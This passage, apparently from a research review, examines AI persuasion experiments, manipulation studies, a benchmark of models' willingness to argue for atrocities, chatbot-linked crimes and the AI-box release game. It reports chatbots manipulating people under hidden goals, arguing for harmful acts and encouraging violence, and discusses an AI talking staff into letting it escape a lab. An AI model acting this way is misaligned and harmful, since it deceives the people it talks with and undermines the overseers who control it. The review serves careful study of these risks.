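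These experiments are good evidence that a conversation can change what people say about a candidate. In Canada and Poland, the change was large enough to matter in a close election if it lasted. The experiments don't show how many votes a conversation would change.

### Belief in conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The four later experiments introduced in the previous section tested whether an AI could also increase such belief.

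Changing a belief is in some ways an easy goal, because the person doesn't have to act and can change their mind again. Costello and colleagues also chose a favourable starting point. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and belief initially averaged 55 out of 100 in the first experiment. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false.

The table shows how far belief changed on a 0–100 scale after the AI argued for or against the theory.

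| AI | Argued for | Argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something else. Even if a control group would have shifted a little, the AI clearly had an effect, because the two groups in the first experiment moved 25.7 points apart.

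OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. The ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims worked much better, for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as without the instruction. Only 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, which shows that a chatbot can mislead people with mostly true statements, as in the paltering described earlier.

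When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, a fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Like OpenAI o1's refusals, this result reflects the model's willingness to promote the theories more than its ability to do so.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least immediately. After the first experiment, an AI told participants that the earlier AI had misled them and corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Part of this fall may be a reaction to learning of the deception. Outside an experiment, a person might never receive a correction, or might receive one only after repeating the theory to others.

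Other people may think less of someone who repeats a theory in public, a risk that private belief does not carry. This may explain the uneven effects on mock social media posts mentioned in the previous section. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 argued for one, that share rose by 8.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant, although Claude had raised belief by 23.2 points.

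### Why the goals do not form one scale

This table brings together the main results. Where there was no control group, the third column gives what the researchers compared instead.

| Goal | Measure | Control rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal personal details | Number of details | Almost none, to an ordinary chatbot | Significantly more |
| Choose a sponsored book | Share choosing one | 26.8%, with a neutral chatbot | +34.4 pp |
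| Prefer a candidate | 0–100 rating | No control; two opposing AIs | Gap of 2.9 (US), 10.0 (Canada), 9.9 (Poland) |
| Say one would vote for a candidate | Share saying so | No control; two opposing AIs | Gap of 2.2 to 9.8 pp |
| Cast a vote for a candidate | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown |
| Support a ballot measure (strong opponents) | 0–100 rating | Control AI; no rate, as this is a rating | +14.8 points |
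| Believe a conspiracy theory | 0–100 rating | No control; rating before the chat, about 55 | +13.6 points |
| Reject a conspiracy theory | 0–100 rating | No control; rating before the chat, about 55 | −12.1 points |

The figures for choosing a book (34.4) and preferring a presidential candidate (2.9) are measured differently, so they don't show that the book choice is about twelve times as easy to influence. The first is a difference between two shares of people, and the second is a distance along a rating scale. The book figure also compares a persuading chatbot with a neutral one, while the candidate figure includes the effects of two persuaders trying to move people in opposite directions.

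Converting everything to standardised effects would not solve the problem, because the researchers chose their participants differently. The 13.6-point rise in conspiracy belief is a standardised effect of 1.19, partly because everyone started out unsure, so the first ratings had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. With a standard deviation of 25, the same rise would have been an effect of 0.54.

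The experiments also used different people, models and instructions, so even when two rows have the same units, comparing them does not show how much harder one goal is than the other. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to different goals, use the same AI for all of them, and include a control group for each goal that had the same opportunity to act but received no persuasion.

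## Crime and serious harm as persuasion goals

Researchers could test the goals in the previous section because a volunteer who gave in lost very little. Nobody can run the same kind of experiment on robbery or murder. Each successful persuasion would lead to a real crime, often with a victim who never agreed to take part, and debriefing the volunteer afterwards could not undo it.

Softer versions of the experiment have problems too. Researchers could stop participants at the last moment, but the participants would already have been talked into wanting to commit a crime, and a later correction might not fully undo that. Researchers could instead tell participants that the crime is imaginary, but would then learn only what people do in a game.

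Even without the ethical problem, an ordinary experiment would be too small to rule out a low but harmful success rate. If an AI urged 10,000 people to commit a crime and none of them did, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million conversations would lead to about 300 crimes.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They test whether models will argue for crimes at all and how well models get people to make small, safe concessions. Obedience experiments and criminal cases offer some evidence of what people will do when others urge them.

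### Whether models will try

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures a model's willingness to persuade rather than its success. An attempt is any text that appears to aim at shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone agrees are harmful. The last category includes mass murder, torture, human trafficking and the sexual abuse of children. The tested model is told to argue for a statement. GPT-4o plays the persuadee, who at first rejects the statement, with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. GPT-4o also judges whether each of the tested model's messages attempts to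 persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals.

Every model argued for the harmless statements. The table shows how often models argued for the clearly harmful acts. The last two rows come from a rerun in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | Most topics |
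| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | None on trafficking, over 15% on some other subjects |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2026) | About 90% or 25%, depending on a setting |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | Almost none |

GPT-4o's safety training has a gap. The model argued for 59 of the 100 harmful acts, but it refused every time a user asked directly for help with the same acts.

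The 2026 results show that a developer can close this gap, but that it can reopen. Gemini 3 Pro attempted to persuade far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro when it used little reasoning, but its attempt rate fell to about 25% when it used more. The amount of reasoning made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. All of these models now have successors, and the rates for earlier Gemini releases varied with no clear trend, so the table is a poor guide to how current models behave.

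Small differences in the table mean little. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the automated judge agreed with their majority view 84% of the time overall and 77% on the harmful topics. GPT-4o's attempt rate ranged from 56% to 74% depending on which models played the judge and the persuadee. The judge also could not grade how hard a model was trying. On a 100-level scale, it chose the right level only about 2% of the time, so APE records only whether a model tried to persuade.

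An attempt rate is more informative when it is low, because a model that never argues for a crime can't talk anyone into one, however persuasive it is on other subjects. A model that nearly always complies may still convince nobody. Kowal and colleagues reply that a message that fails with one person may succeed with another, and that future models may be more persuasive. This is a good reason for developers to reduce attempts, but an attempt rate still doesn't estimate how many people would be persuaded.

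The test also covers only one way a model could cause harm, in which someone orders it to change the mind of a person who disagrees. It does not cover a model that pursues a hidden goal of its own, or one that encourages a user who already has a crime in mind.

### Small concessions in place of crimes

Google DeepMind's manipulation study, published in March 2026, tested whether manipulation worked on real people, but with much lower stakes. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier of two funds. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

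In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the goal but did not ask for manipulation, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

A language model measured propensity by searching the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning a group of people. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies written under instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% of those written without such instructions. These rates are approximate because the judging model, though about 95% accurate on clear examples, agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult.

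The researchers measured efficacy by recording changes in people's beliefs and in what they did with small amounts of money. In the table, "stronger belief" applies to people who began neutral or on the persuader's side, and counts those who moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" applies to people who began on the other side. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

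| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: stronger belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: stronger belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: stronger belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
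| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to, but it was about equally successful. The share of people who changed sides was less than 4 percentage points higher. The counts imply a 95% interval of about −2 to +10 points for this difference, so manipulation could still have a moderate advantage.

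Telling the model to manipulate did make it more persuasive in some cases. More people strengthened their beliefs in the finance conversations, and more switched sides in the health conversations. But the researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how much more manipulative the model became in finance or health.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. A model may use guilt because someone is already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires. The researchers did not correct these results for multiple comparisons.

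Propensity and efficacy can therefore change separately, so a safety test that measures only one can miss a change in the other. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model manipulated more often than its predecessors, but found no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues object that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the study was too small to tell whether the increase was real. The objection is fair because Google's result leaves open whether the newer model was more effective, and a reader could easily mistake that result for evidence that the model was not.

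Propensity may also depend on whether the persuadee is real. When Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants instead of real ones, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose to 64.5% with the manipulative instructions and 22.3% without them. Part of the increase may come from the instructions, since the researchers could allow more aggressive behavior when no person would read the messages. The increase is still a reason for caution about APE, which uses only simulated persuadees.

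### Unequal control groups

Compared with the cards, the AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. One reason is that the cards were much more persuasive in health, where they strengthened the beliefs of 58% of people, compared with 17% in finance.

The difference matters because the study reports its results as odds ratios relative to the cards. In health, 59% of people who met the AI with manipulative instructions strengthened their belief, compared with 49% in finance. But the odds ratio for strengthened belief is about 1.0 in health and 4.8 in finance, which suggests that the AI worked well in finance and not at all in health.

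The researchers suggest that the form of the cards may explain the difference. The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplement, with lines about falling asleep in 15 minutes, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. Personal stories may have been more convincing than analysis.

The AI may also have been worse at discussing health. Participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that topic, possibly because its safeguards kept it close to the information it had been given. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to use the same control condition in every domain, such as a chat about an unrelated topic.

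The study gives little basis for predicting whether AI could persuade people to commit crimes. Its requests were not clearly harmful, even on a small scale. In the US version of the finance task, people could invest a $1 bonus that might double, stay the same or halve, so investing it could have been a sensible choice. Donating to a cause one supports is not a mistake either. A crime also involves a victim, a risk of prison and usually a strong sense that the act is wrong. An experiment with a few dollars has none of these, and raising the sum to a few hundred would not add them.

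### What people do under orders

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s are the best-known evidence that ordinary people will hurt a stranger when someone tells them to. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first published version, 26 of the 40 participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

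Later researchers have stopped the procedure much earlier because it greatly distressed participants. Jerry Burger's 2009 replication ended at 150 volts, just after the actor first demanded to be let out. At that point, 70% of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in a similar version of Milgram's experiment. In a comparable study in Poland, published by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues in 2017, 72 of 80 people pressed the last of ten buttons.

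These results show that pressure can overcome many people's resistance to harming others. But Milgram's experimenter mostly gave orders instead of arguments, was in the same room and represented a respected university. Participants could reasonably assume that a scientist would not let anyone come to serious harm, and some suspected that the shocks were fake. When the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. This version is the closest to a text chatbot, though participants had already met the experimenter in person. The experiments cannot show how many people would obey a chatbot, or would commit a crime with no scientist to take responsibility for it.

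### A criminal case involving a chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. The Independent's *Impact of relationships with AI chatbot programmes ‘worrying’, psychologist says* reports that the court heard Sarai had encouraged him to kill. Chail pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence.

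How much the chatbot contributed is unclear. Prosecutors claimed that Chail had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai, Gizmodo reported. But he had thought about the assassination since adolescence, as revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919, according to Medicine Hat News. His barrister told the court that he had had imaginary friends since childhood and that one had appeared as Sarai. The judge weighed conflicting psychiatric evidence and concluded that Chail had lost touch with reality and become psychotic (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

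The Chail case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone who goes on to attempt a murder. It can't show that he wouldn't have made the attempt without the chatbot, because we can't observe what he would have done if he had never installed the app. A court can establish guilt and choose a sentence without estimating the chatbot's effect.

Recent lawsuits in the United States raise the same problem, though their claims are unproven. One alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned. Another, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

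Cases like these become public because they ended badly. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would also need to know how many people had similar conversations and did nothing, and how many people a chatbot talked out of violence.

### Whether words alone can be enough

The economist Bryan Caplan has said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because words don't work that way. Extended to other extreme acts, the argument has four premises:

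1. A chatbot that can only produce text can affect people only through words.
2. Words influence people by appealing to what they already want, believe or feel.
3. People have such strong reasons and feelings against killing themselves or others that no words could outweigh them.
4. A more intelligent persuader can choose better words but can't escape these limits.

If all four are true, no chatbot could talk anyone into such an act, however intelligent it was.

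The premise about words is true of a text-only chatbot, but the ten-word limit makes the argument look stronger than it is, since Chail exchanged thousands of messages. An AI system that can also send money or speak in a familiar voice would have other means of influence.

Over months, a persuader can change a person's wants and beliefs a little at a time, and may end up appealing to a belief the person did not hold at the start. The idea that words must appeal to existing wants and beliefs is therefore more plausible for a single message than for months of persuasion.

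The weakest point is the assumption that people's resistance is strong enough. It probably is for most people in ordinary circumstances, but people do kill, sometimes at another person's urging. People are also poor judges of how firm this resistance is. Psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted about his obedience experiment predicted that about one participant in a thousand would go up to the highest shock voltage, but almost two-thirds did in the first published version. A person's certainty that no words could persuade them is therefore only weak evidence that they would resist.

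Nobody has tested whether more intelligent AI would overcome the remaining resistance. In the *Levers* study, models trained with far more computation were only slightly more persuasive on political issues. This suggests that persuasiveness will increase gradually, without a sudden leap to mind control, but the same trend may not hold for persuading people to commit violence.

### The AI-box experiments

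The best-known attempt to refute this kind of argument is a game devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In an earlier blog post, Caplan (2017) described Yudkowsky's fear that AI will soon end the world as fanciful, and announced that the two had bet on whether it will happen before 2030.

In the AI box game, one person plays an AI locked in a box and another plays a gatekeeper who has resolved not to let it out. They exchange text messages for at least two hours. The AI player can't offer real bribes or trick the gatekeeper into typing the release by accident. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason but has to keep talking. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002. The first gatekeeper stood to receive $10 for keeping the AI in the box and the second $20, but both released it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game in which the gatekeeper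 also released the AI.

These games show that people who expect to hold firm sometimes give in to words alone, even when the persuader is human. They are much weaker evidence about extreme acts, because releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody and costs the gatekeeper a few dollars. The players also chose to take part. The rules keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. People playing the AI have lost other games, and without a complete record nobody can calculate a success rate. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

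### A few susceptible people

A simpler reply to Caplan accepts that almost everyone would refuse. He describes one person who is confident of resisting, but a persuader who talks with millions of people doesn't need to convince any particular one. If one conversation in a million led to a violent crime, 10 million conversations would lead to about ten crimes. An experiment with 10,000 people would almost certainly record none and would find an average effect near zero. Kowal and colleagues similarly warn that even a small success rate on a subject like terrorism could do significant harm.

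Susceptible people may also seek out chatbots on their own. Chail already had a plan when he confided in Sarai. In a lawsuit reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If such claims are true, the danger comes more from a chatbot agreeing with someone who is ill than from the strength of its arguments.

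This reply also has limits. Some of the people who commit crimes after talking with a chatbot would have done so anyway, so what matters is the increase in crimes, which nobody knows. The reply also applies only when the AI can succeed by persuading any susceptible person. An AI trying to escape from a laboratory would have to persuade one of the few employees with access, and a rule requiring two of them to agree would make this harder. Caplan's argument is therefore more reassuring about a particular, well-prepared person than about a whole population.

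### How rules define harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act covers some of these cases. Besides the subliminal techniques mentioned earlier, Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The same condition of significant harm applies. The harm can fall on that person or on others, and a single victim can be enough.

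The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers larger risks. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU AI Act and the code both define manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

Developers' frameworks set high thresholds as well. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* no longer covers persuasion. A chatbot that led a few unstable users to violence would fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and probably below Google's, so preventing such cases depends mainly on ordinary safety training, monitoring and the courts.

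## Why some people are easier to persuade than others

The effects in the previous sections are averages over hundreds or thousands of people, and individuals may differ greatly from the average. A person's persuadability is how much a given persuader would change their opinion or behaviour from what it would have been otherwise. It depends on the topic as well as the person, so someone might be easy to persuade about bus fares but very hard to persuade about abortion.

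Researchers can't directly measure how persuadable one person is, because they can't observe the same person both with and without the conversation. Comparing the person's ratings from before and after the conversation doesn't solve this, because some of the change may have other causes. A control group can show the average effect of those causes, but not their effect on this person.

### What an average can hide

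An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in ten moved by 100. A small shift in everyone might change few votes, while a complete reversal by a tenth of the population could decide an election.

The spread of the ratings can rule out the most extreme case. Suppose chance alone makes the control group's ratings change with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the chatbot moves everyone by exactly 10 points, the spread in its group is also 10. If it moves one person in ten by 100 points, the spread rises to about 32, which would be obvious. But if it moves half the people by 15 points and the other half by 5, the spread rises only to about 11, which is hard to tell apart from no difference at all. (These figures assume that persuadability is unrelated to the chance changes.)

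An average effect of zero can also hide large positive and negative effects in big subgroups that cancel out, as *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) warns.

### Why moderator tests need so many people

Researchers can't measure the persuasive effect on each individual, so they compare groups. A moderator is a characteristic of the person being persuaded that makes the effect larger or smaller. To test whether knowledge is a moderator, researchers estimate the effect separately for people who know little about an issue and people who know a lot, then test whether the two effects differ. In a regression, they do this with the interaction term mentioned earlier.

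A statistically significant effect in one group but not in another does not show that the first group is easier to persuade. If the effect is 6 points in one group and 3 in the other, each with a standard error of 2, only the effect of 6 is significant. But the difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 2.8, so it could easily be chance.

Testing whether persuasion differs between subgroups requires a far larger sample than testing the average effect. Suppose a study divides *N* people evenly between a chatbot and a control group, and ratings have a standard deviation of σ after adjusting for people's initial ratings. The standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√*N*. If the researchers split the sample into two equal subgroups, the standard error of the difference between the subgroups' effects is 4σ/√*N*, because each subgroup's estimate is less precise and the difference contains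 the errors of both.

Because the standard error is twice as large, a study needs four times as many people to detect a difference between subgroups as big as the average effect. Most differences between subgroups are smaller than that. If σ is 15 points, a study needs about 110 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 8 points, but about 7,000 for the same chance of detecting a 2-point difference between subgroups. Finding no moderators in a study with a few hundred participants is therefore very weak evidence that none exist.

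Moderators are also hard to interpret because researchers randomly assign who talks with the chatbot, but not participants' age, education or knowledge. If well-informed people change their views less, the reason may be their knowledge, or it may be that they are older. To find out whether knowledge itself makes people harder to persuade, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by briefing a random subset of participants before the conversation.

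### Starting opinions and knowledge

The expert comparison is one of the few studies large enough for these tests, with 11,543 conversations in its first two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the size of AI's lead over humans varied with 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics of the people being persuaded. After correction for multiple tests, it varied significantly with two of them.

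AI's lead varied with people's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue. AI led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Its lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined.

These results concern the people for whom AI's lead is larger, who are not necessarily the people who move more. An invented example shows the difference:

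| Group | Effect of AI | Effect of humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Older people | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The AI moves younger people twice as far as older people, but a test of its lead over human persuaders would show no difference between the two groups. So the 12 characteristics that did not significantly change AI's lead may still affect how far people move.

An AI's lead over humans can vary between groups even when its relative advantage is constant. If an AI were always one and a half times as persuasive as a human, it would lead by 5 points in a group that humans move by 10, and by 2 points in a group that humans move by 4. AI's larger lead among people who initially disagreed may mean only that every persuader moved these people further, partly because they had more room to move on the scale, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

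In the *Levers* study, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive methods, the effects were 26.1 and 15.9 points. The figures for all participants include those who disagreed, so the gap between people who disagreed and the other participants must be even wider.

People who disagree can still be persuaded. In the expert comparison, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group. Differences in how far people could move on the scale cannot explain this gap, because the AI and the humans talked with similar opponents.

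### Confidence, personality and education

How easily someone is persuaded seems to depend more on how sure they are of a particular answer than on what kind of person they are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions that had correct answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, that argued for an assigned answer.

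Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. An AI arguing against a correct answer would succeed an estimated 82% of the time with someone who was 50% confident, but 60% of the time with someone who was 90% confident. When the person's answer was wrong, the estimates were 83% and 77%. However, confidence was a poor sign of being right, since about 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

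People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate answers but were no harder to persuade about it. Need for cognition, the inclination to think hard, was a better predictor. For each standard deviation increase in this trait, the AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in this trait may be less willing to examine a long, fluent argument closely.

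The evidence that need for cognition predicts how easily people are persuaded is moderate. It was one of ten subscales of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, and the only one whose link with changes in confidence remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Its link with changed answers just missed significance (p = 0.054). Everyone who took the questionnaire was an undergraduate at one US university. No control group answered again without advice, so the trait may partly predict who sticks to an answer with or without advice.

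Broad personality traits have been worse predictors of persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that none of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) predicted how people's confidence shifted after a conversation with an AI. Knowledge of AI did not predict it either. Agreeable and conscientious people did report more trust in the AI, which suggests that a trait can affect how someone feels about a chatbot without affecting how much it persuades them.

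Evidence is mixed on whether people who trust AI are easier for it to persuade. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested how much people trusted an AI whose explanations were misleading. People who already trusted AI were more susceptible, while older people and those with graduate degrees were more resistant. But the outcome was trust in the AI, so it is not surprising that earlier trust predicted it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured political opinions. In its preregistered tests, persuasion did not vary significantly with people's trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics or variety of news sources. The confirmatory sample of 1,523 people was large enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

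Most of these studies cover a single session, but in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations. Each person always talked with the same AI model about the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). Before each conversation, they completed short questionnaires on the Big Five, need for cognition and trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 100 how much their opinion had changed.

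Repeated measurements make these data useful for studying individuals. A large change in one week could come from an unusually good conversation, while large changes in all four weeks would more likely reflect something about the person. But someone who changes their views every week may be easy to persuade in general or just undecided about climate change. Researchers would need to test each person on several topics to tell which. Carrillo and colleagues also had no control group and relied on people's own judgement of how much they had changed, so a trait that predicts these ratings may predict willingness to report a change more than it predicts persuasion.

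### India, the United Kingdom and the United States

Google DeepMind's manipulation study, by Akbulut and colleagues, is one of the few to include a large sample from outside Europe and North America, with 2,762 participants in India. The researchers tested four outcomes in each of three domains and found differences between countries in all 12 tests. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12.

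In the conversations about health and public policy, fewer Indian participants strengthened their beliefs, but more of them agreed to take an action or give up money. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs about a policy and to donate.

These comparisons do not show that AI is more persuasive in one country than in another, because the researchers combined each country's AI group with its control group, who only read cards. Suppose 30% of Indians donate after talking with an AI and 28% after reading the cards, while 15% of Britons donate after talking with an AI and 13% after reading the cards. Indians are 15 percentage points more likely to donate, but the AI adds 2 points in both countries. To compare the AI's effect, researchers would need to test whether the gap between the AI and control groups differs between countries.

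The materials also differed between countries. Participants discussed their own country's policies, such as farm subsidies in India, and the investment funds had different names and returns. The bonus they could donate was $3 in the US, £3 in the UK and ₹180 in India. Some of the differences in results between countries may therefore come from the tasks rather than the people.

The same problem affects comparisons between the election experiments described earlier, where the gap in candidate preference was about 10 points in Canada and Poland but 2.9 in the United States. Those experiments differed in their candidates and campaigns as well as their voters. Akbulut and colleagues are right that developers should not assume a result from one country holds in another, but their data don't show which country's users are at greater risk.

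### The case that people respond much alike

Many people believe that political opponents ignore evidence, or even that arguing with them makes them more extreme, a reaction psychologists call backlash. In the classic study, Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in 1979 that supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a draft book on experiments about US politics, argues instead that groups with very different opinions respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. An argument for immigration makes both its supporters and its opponents slightly more favourable, so the two groups move in parallel and still disagree afterwards. Coppock attributes the evidence for backlash to weak research designs. Lord, Ross and Lepper, for example, asked people to judge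 how their own views had changed, as Talk2AI does.

The evidence against backlash is strong. Across 20 experiments, Coppock (2016) found no subgroup, whether defined by demographics or earlier opinion, that moved away from the information it received. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 presidential campaign adverts on 34,000 people in 59 experiments and found small effects whichever party the viewers supported.

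The claim that groups move by the *same amount* is harder to test, because equal changes in underlying opinion can look unequal on a survey. Suppose 50% of one group and 90% of another support a policy, and an argument shifts everyone's underlying opinion by half a standard deviation. If people say yes whenever their opinion passes a threshold, support rises by about 19 percentage points in the first group, to 69%, and by about 6 points in the second, to 96%. This could partly explain the larger effects on opponents in the *Levers* study, so those effects don't refute Coppock.

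People within a group can also differ greatly even when the group averages are similar. Republicans and Democrats could both move by 5 points on average while some members of each party moved by 30 and others not at all. Persuasion may also affect opinions and actions differently. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* reanalysed earlier research using the persuasion rate and found that effects varied greatly between people.

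### Tailoring the message to the person

Campaigns have long hoped to exploit differences between people through microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to small groups. AI makes this easier, since a chatbot can write a new argument for every listener. But tailoring works only if people differ in which messages persuade them most, not just in how easily they are persuaded.

In this invented example, half of the audience is young and half is old:

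| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: young people | 12 | 10 |
| Case 1: old people | 6 | 4 |
| Case 2: young people | 12 | 6 |
| Case 2: old people | 4 | 10 |

In case 1, young people are at least twice as persuadable, but argument A persuades everyone more than argument B does, so a campaign gains nothing by tailoring its argument to each group. It might gain by spending more of its budget on young people. In case 2, either argument alone moves the audience by 8 points on average, while giving each group the argument that works better on it moves the audience by 11.

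The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Matz and colleagues (2024). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that they ran four studies with 1,788 participants, on subjects such as exercise, the environment and charitable giving, and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the reader were significantly more influential than untailored ones.

The *Levers* study found a much smaller effect from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the chatbot's prompt, trained models on conversations that included this information along with nine demographic and political details, and gave all of it to the reward model that chose the replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the effect without it.

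Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.11 points. If precision depends only on the number of people, a similar study with 1,788 participants would have a standard error of about 0.7 points and could not reliably detect a gain below about 2 points. Small studies that report a significant gain will therefore tend to overestimate it.

The studies also differed in format. Matz and colleagues used written messages, which can be tailored to a reader only if the writer knows something about them in advance. The *Levers* study used conversations, in which people explain their objections and even a chatbot with no personal data can answer them. Its untailored chatbots were therefore already adapting to each person, so a profile could add less.

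*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews this research and notes that large studies found little gain from microtargeting over strong generic prompts. Tailoring may help more when the alternative is a weak message. The review also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

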